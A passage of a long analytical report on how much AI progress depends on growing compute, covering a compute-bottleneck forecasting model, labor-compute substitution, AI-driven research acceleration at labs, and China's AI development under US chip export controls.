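They want to prevent even one secret project from reaching superintelligence, so they would naturally worry about chips that would make little difference to the general pace of AI. They are also advocates who expect AI to advance quickly, so they would be likely to expect progress to continue without new chips. But they have good reason to prefer the simplest plan that would work, and monitoring a handful of chip factories would be much simpler than finding millions of chips in data centers around the world.

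## How much AI progress depends on growing computing power

If the stock of AI chips stopped growing, researchers could still improve AI by finding better methods. This would therefore stop progress only if finding those methods also took more chips each year. To some extent it does, because researchers need chips to run the experiments that test their ideas. Experts disagree about how far human researchers, and now AI systems, can make up for experiments that a lab can't run.

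### A model that ties progress to compute

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, start from the view that compute is the bottleneck. They measure progress by time horizon: the length of software task, in hours of a skilled person's work, that an AI completes half the time. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, found that this length doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. OpenAI's compute for research and training also grew at a steady exponential rate between 2018 and 2025. The model links the two trends with two equations:

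Y = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

In the first, Y is the time horizon, C is the compute used to train a model, and A is the quality of the algorithms. If better methods let a lab train an equally good model with half the compute, A has doubled. F is whatever function turns effective compute, which is A times C, into a time horizon.

The second equation gives the speed at which algorithms improve. E is the compute spent on experiments, λ measures how much extra experiments help, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by A shows that the growth rate of A is proportional to E^λ ÷ A^β. As algorithms get better, their growth slows, unless labs run enough extra experiments to compensate. The two effects balance when:

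growth rate of A = (λ ÷ β) × growth rate of E

Compute has been growing so fast that algorithms settle into this balance within months. If labs also keep the split of compute between training and experiments constant, C, E and A all grow in step with total compute. Time horizon and compute both grew steadily, so F must be a power law, meaning that each doubling of effective compute multiplies the time horizon by the same factor. Halving the growth rate of compute therefore halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

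This result comes from the model's assumptions, and nobody has measured what happens when compute growth halves. OpenAI's staff also grew steadily, by about 1.6 times a year, so a model based on staff numbers could have fit the same data with a similar line. When Whitfill and colleagues added human researchers to the second equation, they found that halving compute growth would cut the growth of the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. That version does not account for AI systems that do research.

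### The test on Llama and Qwen

The model's assumption that F is a power law can be tested with existing data. If it is correct, models built with the same algorithms but different amounts of compute should fall on a straight line when time horizon is plotted against compute on logarithmic scales. Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 suit this test because each comes in several sizes built with nearly the same methods.

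Whitfill and colleagues fitted one common slope to 30 data points from the two families, covering about four orders of magnitude of training compute. Compute explained 90.6% of the variation that remained after allowing for each family's starting level on each benchmark. The largest models did a little worse than the line predicted. Meta had trained every size of Llama 3.1 on the same text, so the biggest models had too little data for their size. When the researchers corrected for this, the share of variation explained rose to 94.9%.

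The slope was about 0.454, so ten times the effective compute makes the time horizon about 2.8 times as long. Doubling the time horizon takes about 4.6 times the effective compute.

The evidence is weaker than the fit suggests, because it covers only two model families and most of the time horizons were inferred from other benchmarks. The Llama figures come from METR's own task suite, but were measured less carefully than usual. A slightly curved line fits better, at 97.2%, which would mean that extra compute helps less as models grow. The test also holds algorithms fixed, so it provides no evidence about the second equation, which matters most in a chip collapse.

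### The forecast and what happened in 2026

To forecast the time horizon, Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's projection of its spending on compute, which The Information reported in September 2025. In this projection, compute grows at close to its old pace until about 2028 and then more slowly. The researchers forecast that AI will complete one-month tasks half the time in 2033, rather than in 2029 as the old trend implies. The 80% milestone for the same tasks is delayed by seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress toward them has to happen after growth slows. In a version of the forecast that uses a curved line, even the 50% milestone for one-week tasks is delayed by seven years, compared with two in the main version.

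Benchmarks have since improved much faster than this. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, estimated that the time horizon was doubling around every three months, even counting only models that met strict cost limits. Under the old trend, the time horizon would reach one month in 2029, five to seven doublings after the paper came out in November 2025. At three months each, those doublings would take 16 to 21 months and end between March and August 2027.

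Compute can't explain a drop in the doubling time of time horizons from seven months to three. In the model, that drop requires the growth rate of compute to rise 2.3-fold, which would turn fourfold growth a year into 25-fold. Anthropic's spending on compute is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Chips also do more work per dollar over time, but this adds far too little to reach 25-fold.

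New methods can also arrive suddenly, which a smooth equation doesn't capture. On Epoch AI's index of capability, which combines many benchmarks, the best models have gained 14 points a year since OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models in September 2024. These models work through a problem at length before answering. Models without this ability gained 6 points a year. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz concludes from OpenAI's figures that pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, improved little in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later stages of training and from reasoning, with the larger GPT-4.5 as the exception. Reasoning also requires compute, and a model that thinks longer uses more of it.

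Benchmarks may also exaggerate AI progress. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that tests favor well-defined tasks that a computer can grade. Naam also argues that the length of real research tasks OpenAI's agents complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations from METR's chart would suggest.

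OpenAI's figures look better at lower reliability. In March its agents completed 23% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and in October they completed 35% of tasks twice as long, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report. So the task length at which agents succeed 23% of the time more than doubled in seven months, which is faster than the old trend even in messy real work. OpenAI acknowledges that some of the gain may come from researchers choosing different tasks to hand over.

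The forecast's dates therefore look too late. Its main claim, about what happens when compute growth slows, remains untested because no slowdown has happened yet. But measurements from 2026 did show that growth in time horizons can speed up without a matching rise in compute, which the model rules out.

### What the model gives if compute stops growing

Even with its pessimistic assumptions, the model doesn't produce a sudden halt. Suppose that E stops growing at a moment when algorithms are improving at rate g. From the second equation, the growth rate s years later is:

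g ÷ (1 + β × g × s)

and algorithms have improved by a factor of:

(1 + β × g × s)^(1 ÷ β)

The growth rate keeps falling but never reaches zero. From their time-horizon data, Whitfill and colleagues estimate that algorithms have been improving about 3.5-fold a year, with a 95% range of roughly 2-fold to 37-fold. A 3.5-fold gain corresponds to g = 1.25, the natural logarithm of 3.5. If β is 1, which is an assumption, each year without new compute adds the same amount, 1.25 times the starting level. With training compute frozen too, the slope of 0.454 converts the gain in algorithms into a time horizon:

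| Years after compute stops growing | Algorithms if compute had kept growing | Algorithms with compute frozen | Time horizon with compute frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5 times better | 2.3 times better | 1.4 times longer |
| 2 | 12 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 43 | 4.8 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 525 | 7.3 | 2.5 |

A lab whose models handled one-day tasks would, three years later, have models that handled two-day tasks. If the time horizon had kept doubling every seven months, it would have grown 35-fold over the same period. Anyone who had planned on the old trend would experience this drastic slowdown as a crisis, but the models would still be getting better.

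The result depends on β, but the paper uses no value for β alone. It cites Ho and Whitfill's estimate that λ ÷ β is about 0.95 at OpenAI. Economists usually assume that λ is at most 1, because researchers working in parallel sometimes duplicate each other's work. If λ is 1, then β is 1.05, and three years without new compute improve algorithms 4.6-fold. If λ is 0.5, then β is 0.53, and the improvement is 8-fold. The time horizon would grow 2.0-fold in the first case and 2.6-fold in the second, so the uncertainty about β affects the time horizon less than it affects the improvement in algorithms.

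A growing research staff would also help. Ho and Whitfill estimated that labor accounts for about two-thirds of the research input at OpenAI and experiments for one-third. If staff kept growing 1.6-fold a year while compute stayed flat, algorithms would eventually improve by a steady 35% or so a year for as long as the hiring lasted. But a war over Taiwan would bring a recession, and a lab might struggle to hire that fast.

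### Can labor replace compute?

The model assumes that researchers are never the bottleneck, and its results change a lot if more or better researchers can make up for missing experiments. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, σ. A lab can replace much of its compute with labor if σ is well above 1, but if σ is 0, the two work only in fixed proportions, like the dies and memory in a chip.

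Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. When wages rise relative to the price of compute, a company that can substitute easily will use more compute per employee. Their data covered 27 company-years, and they analyzed them in two ways:

- Counting all research compute alike gave σ = 2.58. On that figure, a 10% rise in wages relative to compute leads a lab to use about 28% more compute per employee, so the two replace each other easily.
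- Counting the number of experiments close to the size of the largest models gave σ = −0.10. Theory doesn't allow a negative value, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from 0, which would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

The difference comes from the price of experiments. Compute became much cheaper, but the largest models grew so fast that an experiment at nearly their size became more expensive.

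The data can't show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was always one-third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. That report is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's finding that most of OpenAI's research compute that year went to experiments. Using the wrong ratio does no harm if the true ratio was constant, but it distorts both results if the true ratio changed over time. The assumption is a bigger problem in the second version, because training compute is then both the outcome and one of the variables used to explain it, which makes the nearly perfect fit of 98.2% partly automatic.

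The second version's implications for a chip freeze are also less bleak than they first appear. Experiments become scarce in that version because the largest models keep growing. If no new chips arrived and labs kept their models the same size, they could run as many near-frontier experiments each year as before. Adding researchers would help little, but existing research would continue.

### Could AI improve itself on a fixed stock of chips?

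AI systems that do research could make more difference than new staff, because better algorithms let the same chips run more of them. If one AI researcher initially needs c units of compute, a lab with K units for running them has A × K ÷ c researchers once algorithms are A times as efficient. Doubling A doubles the number of researchers with the same chips. The extra researchers then improve A further, and the process repeats. If each round of improvement is larger than the last, the result is called a software-only intelligence explosion.

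Whitfill and Wu worked out the conditions under which improvement explodes. If labor can't replace experiments (σ below 1), ideas must get easier to find as algorithms improve, which Whitfill and Wu consider implausible. If labor replaces experiments easily (σ above 1), λ ÷ β must exceed 1. If σ = 1, the product of λ ÷ β and labor's share of research must exceed 1.

The figures for OpenAI miss both of the last two thresholds. The ratio of 0.95 is just under 1, and multiplying it by labor's two-thirds share gives 0.64. The first miss is so narrow that a small error in the estimate would reverse it. But even a loop that doesn't explode can soften a chip freeze a great deal. With β = 1 and AI doing all the research labor, three years without new compute give:

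| What drives better algorithms | Algorithms after three years | Time horizon after three years |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments only | 4.8 times better | 2.0 times longer |
| Experiments and AI labor together | 11 | 2.9 |
| AI labor alone, replacing experiments completely | 31 | 4.8 |
| No freeze: compute keeps growing as before | 43 | 35 |

In the third row, algorithms improve almost as fast as they did when compute was growing. The time horizon still falls far behind the old trend, because training runs can't get bigger. To keep up with that trend without more training compute, algorithms would have to improve by more than they ever have.

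These rows show only how many AI researchers the chips can run. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, a 2026 paper, separates this effect from a second one, in which more capable models take over tasks that only people could do before. Its model has a fixed stock of chips and leaves out the compute needed for experiments, which the paper acknowledges could be the real bottleneck.

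Tom Davidson and others have debated whether the need to run experiments would hold AI researchers back. Whitfill and Wu recommend Davidson's essay on the question as a summary. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) lists ways around the problem. Researchers could get better at predicting large-scale results from small tests, make each experiment more efficient, or choose approaches that need less compute. Some advances in algorithms need no experiments.

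The same paper gives a strong reason for doubt. Estimates of how much progress research effort produces come from years when compute was growing quickly, so some of what looks like software progress may be the effect of larger training runs. For example, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings large gains when training compute is high but fairly small ones when it is low. This objection would matter less in a freeze than in a world that had never built large data centers, because labs would keep the scale they had reached and every method that works at that scale. They would miss out only on methods that need a larger one.

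### What the labs have measured

Anthropic gave METR access to internal data from August to October 2026. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models have improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause this speedup. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributes about 80% of it to the use of AI in research, though with a lot of uncertainty.

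The study is the best direct evidence that labor can substitute for compute, but outsiders can't check much of it. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The index also measures tasks that are easy to verify, so it may overstate real improvement. METR saw no major bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data for the next 12 months, but said it had little confidence in this conclusion, having changed its mind several times during the work.

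Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects that METR looked at training compute and gave too little weight to compute for experiments. A company whose researchers become more productive has every reason to buy them more chips, and those chips then cause part of the speedup. Allowing for this, Tadepalli puts AI's share below 50%. One version of the argument uses a formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

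software progress ∝ labor^0.55 × research compute^0.45

With compute unchanged, ten times the labor would make progress about 3.5 times as fast, and making it 1.9 times as fast would take about 3.2 times the labor. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic's staff told METR in informal polls that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. If they were right, the formula implies that progress would be almost four times as fast, about twice what METR measured. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence.

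The formula also gives a rough estimate of how a shortage would slow progress. Three years of flat chip deliveries would leave a lab with about a sixth of the compute it had expected. Its software progress would then run at about 45% of the planned pace, and the lab would need more than four times the planned labor to make up the difference.

OpenAI asked 101 of its research staff about the same trade-off, in a survey on what they would give up for three months to keep their coding agents. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or 30% of its compute, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*. If both losses would slow a team equally, the exponents in Greenblatt's formula must be about 0.41 for labor and 0.59 for compute. Either loss would then slow the team by about a fifth, so the agents would add roughly that much speed,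 far less than doubling it. The answers are hypothetical, though, and staff who still have agents can hand them the work of missing colleagues, which makes losing people look less harmful than it would be without agents.

Automation at OpenAI is also uneven. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that by October the company's agents completed 46% of the two-to-four-hour tasks without help, double the share in March. They succeeded at 79% of the work of monitoring training runs but only 25% of the work of writing code for the systems that run models. People still supplied most of the central ideas behind the company's latest models, although some pretraining researchers said they had developed ideas with the agent Codex, and one credited it with key insights. The agents also lack what OpenAI's staff call research taste, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia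 artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026).

METR has also tested the value of better AI experimentally. It randomly assigned participants either Anthropic's newer Fable 5 or its older Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours to speed up a script that trains a model. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speedup, according to METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). The task is a small piece of algorithmic progress, since a faster script does the same training with less chip time. But this was a pilot with a single task, and improvements to one script may be easier to find than a new way of training models.

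### AI labor also needs chips

The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October, at the prices customers pay. That would rent about 42 H100s around the clock at $2.40 an hour, the most that labs were reported to be paying in the spring, or about 17 at the $5.97 an hour that Amazon charged in October. A thousand such researchers would keep between 17,000 and 42,000 H100s busy, up to 2.4% of the 1.74 million H100e that OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. The median researcher probably uses fewer chips than this, because customer prices include OpenAI's profit. The heaviest users spent almost ten times as much, which raises the average.

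The share is small now, but Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* shows how quickly it could grow. If that pace continued, those 1,000 researchers would need all 1.74 million H100e within five to seven months. Long before then, OpenAI would have to take chips from customers or experiments, or slow the growth in its use of agents. During a chip freeze, every extra AI researcher would compete for chips with the experiments that test its ideas, unless better algorithms let the same chips run more agents.

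### Why AI is getting cheaper

Falling prices show how much more AI companies can get from a given amount of compute. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill, and found that it fell about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3-mini could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Just under 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

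Other estimates vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier work that found yearly declines of 24.5-fold on one set of mathematics problems and 3.2-fold on another.

Cheaper chips account for a small part of the 13-fold annual decline in the price of AI. Roodman and Bye say that this price has fallen six times as fast as the price of compute. If they are comparing rates on a logarithmic scale, compute became about 1.5 times cheaper each year, which leaves a decline of about 8.5-fold from other sources. These include better algorithms and better software for running models. Companies cutting their profit margins may also explain part of the decline. Nils Lehr, a commenter on the article, pointed out that investors were covering large losses at AI companies, so some low prices may be subsidized.

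Growth in compute also contributed in a way that the price of chips doesn't capture. A company can improve a small, cheap model by training it for longer or on a larger model's answers, and both take compute that isn't included in the cost of answering a question. Nobody outside the companies knows how much compute went into training the cheapest models, so the 8.5-fold figure is an upper limit on what better methods achieved alone. It also can't replace the 3.5-fold estimate for algorithms, which measures the compute needed to train a model, while Roodman and Bye measure the price of using one.

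The cost of matching a given score would probably fall more slowly in a freeze. That cost falls about 75-fold a year when a model first reaches the score, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. If the best models improved only slowly, fewer scores would be new enough to be in the early, fast phase.

Even the slower rate would free a lot of chips. OpenAI used about half of its compute in 2025 to serve users. If it could serve the same users with 4.7 times less compute, it could move nearly 40% of its chips to research, giving it about 1.8 times as much research compute. The real gain would be smaller, because lower profit margins don't free any chips and users tend to ask for more when AI gets cheaper.

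## China's AI under chip export controls

The United States has barred sales of the best AI chips to China since October 2022. This is the closest thing in the history of AI to an experiment in cutting a large AI industry off from its hardware. Chinese models kept improving, and for most of that time the best were between four and fourteen months behind the best American ones. But the bans reduced China's chip supply less than one might expect, and Chinese developers could learn from foreign models throughout.

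### What Washington banned and allowed

American policy changed direction several times, and from 2025 Beijing added restrictions of its own.

| Date | American rule | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Bans sales of advanced AI chips to China | Nvidia designs slower versions for Chinese customers |
| October 2023 | Covers more chips, including those slower versions | Nvidia designs the H20, which is weaker still |
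| April 2025 | Requires a license for the H20 | H20 sales to China stop |
| July 2025 | Allows the H20 again | Beijing restricts H20 imports |
| January 2026 | Allows the H200 and similar chips case by case | Beijing holds up most deliveries |
| November 2026 | Restricts renting out chips abroad to Chinese companies | Beijing promises countermeasures |

The H200 belongs to the generation before Blackwell. According to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*, American officials seem to have decided that controlled sales would slow China's efforts to make its own chips. The rule allowing these sales required Nvidia to send the chips through the United States for testing, pay a 25% tariff on them, and ship no more than half as many to China as to American customers.

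By May 11, 2026 the Commerce Department had licensed 879,868 Nvidia H200s and comparable AMD chips, according to Báo Quảng Ninh's *Mỹ chưa cần siết thêm hạn chế xuất khẩu chip Nvidia* (2026). The two companies had asked for more than 3.4 million. China's own government caused part of the shortage. It wanted Chinese technology companies to buy domestic processors, and about 600,000 H200s ended up in Hong Kong waiting for permission to enter the mainland, as Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) reported. On November 17 Nvidia said it had stopped shipping H200s to China, without giving a reason.

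Under the November rule on rented chips, a data center anywhere in the world now needs an American license for its chips if it gives Chinese-owned companies access to more than the computing power of about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Chip exports to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil also need licenses, unless the buyer is an American company that meets reporting requirements.

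### China's share of AI compute

About 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. China's share comes to about 2 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents (H100e) sold by the end of 2025.

*China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) cites a projection by the market researcher IDC that China would have 1,037 exaFLOPS of AI compute at 16-bit precision by the end of 2025. An H100 provides about 0.99 petaFLOPS at that precision, so the projection equals a little over 1 million H100e. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) implies that China had legally imported or produced about 1.2 million H100e by then and had smuggled in roughly another 660,000. An official count would probably leave out smuggled chips, so the projection agrees fairly well with Epoch AI's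 figure for legal chips.

The gap between individual Chinese and American companies and data centers is wider than the gap between the national totals. According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), Huawei's data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 81,000 H100e, which is 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. DeepSeek, one of China's best-known AI companies, reportedly has the equivalent of about 20,000 of Nvidia's H-series chips. OpenAI had more than 80 times that capacity at the end of 2025.

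Export controls explain only part of this gap. Epoch AI reports that China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much AI revenue as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. They would have bought fewer chips than their American rivals even without the controls.

### How far behind China is

In May 2026 Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. This gap is between open and closed models, though people often read it as China's lag because the strongest open models are Chinese. Alibaba keeps some of its strongest models closed, and OpenAI and Google have released open ones.

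Comparing the two countries directly gives a longer lag. According to Epoch AI, every model at the frontier of its capability index from 2023 to December 2025 was American, and Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to fourteen.

On the index behind the May finding, Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot released on April 20, 2026, scored 151.6. OpenAI's GPT-5 had scored 150.0 in August 2025, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro 153.5 in November. Kimi was therefore between five and eight and a half months behind the American frontier. scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that such a range is unavoidable because labs release models only every few weeks or months. Comparing a Chinese model with the American model scoring just above it understates the lag, and comparing it with the one just below overstates it. The index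 also has a margin of error of several points, which is enough to shift the estimated lag by months.

Other estimates run from near parity to more than a year:

- The Stanford AI Index put the performance gap between the top models at 2.7%, according to Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026). A small gap in scores can still be a lag of months. On Epoch AI's index the four-month gap between open and closed models was 8 points, only about 5% of the leading model's score.
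- CAISI, the US government's AI testing center, put the lag at about eight months in May 2026, according to the forum thread *Chinese AI models are ~8 months behind and falling further behind*. A commenter noted that DeepSeek did worse on private tests than on public benchmarks. The company may have tuned its model to the public ones, but only the government can run the private tests, so outsiders can't check them.
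- DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly told investors that the company was 12 to 18 months behind the leading American companies and hoped to cut this to between three and six.

China's lag in AI does not seem to have grown much under the controls. In early 2024, more than a dozen engineers and industry insiders said that China was at least a year behind and perhaps falling further back, according to The Straits Times' *China’s rush to dominate AI comes with a twist*. Those were impressions, so they don't prove that the gap has narrowed since. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the distance between open and closed models grew slightly between October 2025 and May 2026, which hints that China's lag may now be widening.

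### What Chinese developers say

Liang thinks compute is the main obstacle. He told investors that "the biggest gap between us and the US lies in resources," according to minutes quoted in Zhang's *DeepSeek Founder Says China’s Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*. He attributed the gaps in talent, models and applications to the gap in computing power, according to Dinheiro Vivo's *DeepSeek diz que computação é maior desvantagem da China*.

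DeepSeek has not confirmed that the transcript of the meeting is genuine (OKdiario, *DeepSeek pone cifras a la brecha tecnológica con EEUU*, 2026), but the company's reaction suggests that it is. Fan and Li (2026) reported in *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* that DeepSeek suspended its next round of fundraising days after the remarks spread online. Liang also had a reason to stress compute, because he was asking investors for money that could buy chips.

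He also reportedly said that DeepSeek got comparable results with about a twentieth of its American rivals' compute. That understates the gap with OpenAI, which had over 40 times as much compute as DeepSeek even after subtracting the half of its chips that serve users. In his view, some research needs few chips and depends on ideas, such as work on chain of thought, the method behind reasoning models, according to a Chinese summary of the transcript, 凤凰网科技's *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）* (2026).

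Martin Lau, president of Tencent, said the November rule on rented chips "sets everyone back in China," according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China*. Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive* reported that a Huawei executive claimed in 2025 that Chinese chipmakers had largely overcome the American curbs. Tencent buys chips and Huawei sells them, so each had a commercial reason for its view.

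### Smuggled and rented chips

Epoch AI estimates that smuggled chips provided roughly a third of China's compute by the end of 2025. Its researchers first added up the diversions alleged in indictments and press investigations, which came to almost 300,000 H100e. In the largest case, prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers. The researchers then scaled up the total, assuming that investigators had found between 10% and 80% of all smuggling, most likely about a quarter, and reduced the result to allow for false allegations and chips that never reached China. This gave a median estimate of 530,000 H100e.

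The other calculation multiplies the number of dealers selling banned chips inside China by the number of chips each one sold, which gives 700,000. The combined estimate is 660,000, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The range is wide because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected, and the assumed detection rate comes partly from studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud.

Trade statistics also suggest that banned chips are reaching China. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The Indian Express reported that researchers found numerical patterns in leading Chinese open-weight models that suggest their developers trained them on Blackwell chips, which the United States has never allowed to be sold to China. By June 2026, large Chinese technology companies were increasingly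 buying banned chips directly instead of through middlemen, according to a Chinese press report in ETO's *Chinese AI undercuts American models* (2026).

Renting chips was simpler and, until November 2026, generally legal. By late 2025, Alibaba and ByteDance were training models in Southeast Asian data centers (Semafor, *China tech giants move AI training offshore to tap Nvidia chips*, 2025). The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimated that rented chips could make up 25% of China's AI compute by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027 (Singh, *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*). If the 25% estimate is right, Chinese companies can use about a third more compute than China has within its borders, and their share of the world total is closer to 13% than 10%.

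The true figure could be much higher. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, a post from May 2026, estimates it at between 670,000 and 9 million H100e. The range is wide because cloud companies don't publish what they rent to whom. The upper figure assumes that Chinese customers rent nearly all the cloud compute that American labs don't, which is hard to believe.

The investment bank Jefferies thought the November rule might cost Nvidia $44 billion to $62 billion of data-center revenue in 2027, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, expected no loss because other customers were waiting for the same chips. If Kress is right, the rule will move chips from Chinese users to others without reducing the total number worldwide.

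### Huawei's chips

Huawei designs China's leading AI chips but cannot make enough of them. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. Nvidia's chips are also far more powerful, so Huawei's output provides less than 4% as much total compute, about 880,000 H100 equivalents compared with about 23 million for Nvidia. The H200s and AMD chips that the US government had licensed by May would have given China about as much compute as Huawei's output for the year.

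High-bandwidth memory is the main limit. Huawei's supply in 2026 comes from several sources, including what is left of the stockpile it built up before the 2024 controls:

| Huawei chip | Estimated units in 2026 | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | A slower kind, probably Chinese |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Samsung HBM, stockpiled or smuggled |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
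| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. China also stockpiled logic dies from TSMC, which went into many of its 2025 chips. The Chinese manufacturer SMIC now makes most of the dies, but without EUV machines it fits only about half as many transistors into the same area as TSMC does for Nvidia's Rubin chips. Epoch AI expects that disadvantage to last until at least 2030.

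Liang reportedly said that four of Huawei's chips equal one of Nvidia's. In *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, Cunningham (2026) calculated that this is about right for running a finished model, which takes three to five Huawei chips for each Nvidia chip. Training a frontier model takes eight to ten, because it requires more arithmetic and constant communication between chips. Chinese chips also have less reliable software. In *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Epoch AI therefore expects Chinese developers to prefer Western chips for training when they can get them.

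Training on Chinese chips is possible, however. The delivery company Meituan says it trained a model called LongCat 2.0 on more than 50,000 of them. Cunningham finds the claim plausible and estimates that the run used about 10²⁵ calculations over 33 days. That is about half as much computation as GPT-4 needed in 2023 and a fiftieth of the estimate for Grok 4. LongCat performs well below the best models.

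### Training with less compute

Chinese developers also reduced the computation needed for training. DeepSeek trained its V3 model in 57 days on 2,048 H800s, one of the slower chips Nvidia made for China, using about 2.8 million chip-hours. The often-quoted cost of $5.6 million covers only that final run, not earlier research and experiments.

One important method is the mixture of experts, a design that uses only a small part of the model for each token. LongCat has 1.6 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned, but uses about 48 billion of them at a time. This cuts the computation needed for training by a factor of about 33, compared with using every parameter. Moonshot's Kimi K3 is larger than LongCat, and some Western commentators rank it with the frontier models. Cunningham estimates that its training took roughly 2.4 × 10²⁵ calculations, assuming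 Moonshot used as much text as Meituan did.

Efficiency helps Chinese companies keep pace but can't easily put them ahead, because they publish many of their methods and American labs can use them on far more chips. Efficiency also helps less with the experiments that come before the final training run. Cunningham notes that the final run may take a fifth or less of the total compute a new model needs.

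### Learning from American models

Chinese developers have had help from foreign open models, which a chip ban can't stop. In 2023 the start-up 01.AI topped a ranking of open models with a system that used technology from Meta's LLaMA. Tobin reports in *China fuelling AI goals with state backing, open source, infra funding* that Chinese programmers turned to open models, mostly Meta's, when OpenAI blocked access from China in July 2024. A year later, Chinese open models were among the best in the world.

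Distillation is a more direct way to learn from a foreign model. A developer asks a strong model many questions and trains a weaker one on the answers. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that this appeals to companies short of compute because one expensive query can be reused many times. In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University turned about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 into 10,750 training examples for one of Alibaba's models. The Reuters investigation, published by NDTV as *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*, reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found that distillation had spread from universities to industry.

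In September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale," The Next Web reported that month in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...*. American officials had warned Chinese regulators in July that some of this distillation could be theft of intellectual property. The Chinese side replied that distillation is a standard technique and offered to act where it amounted to theft, but made no firm commitment. Distillation isn't illegal in itself, though OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models.

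The two sides also disagree about how much distillation matters. One US official told Reuters that the US government considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

The evidence fits the developers' account better. A few thousand answers can teach a model to reason or use tools, but only after it has learned most of what it knows from an enormous amount of text. Meituan trained LongCat on more than 35 trillion tokens, and that stage needs chips no matter how good the later training is. Designs such as mixture of experts save compute without help from American models. However, the developers have an interest in playing down distillation, and no one has measured how much worse Chinese models would be without it. The Shanghai researchers themselves warned that relying on it too much could leave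 developers dependent on other companies' breakthroughs.

### What the case shows about a chipocalypse

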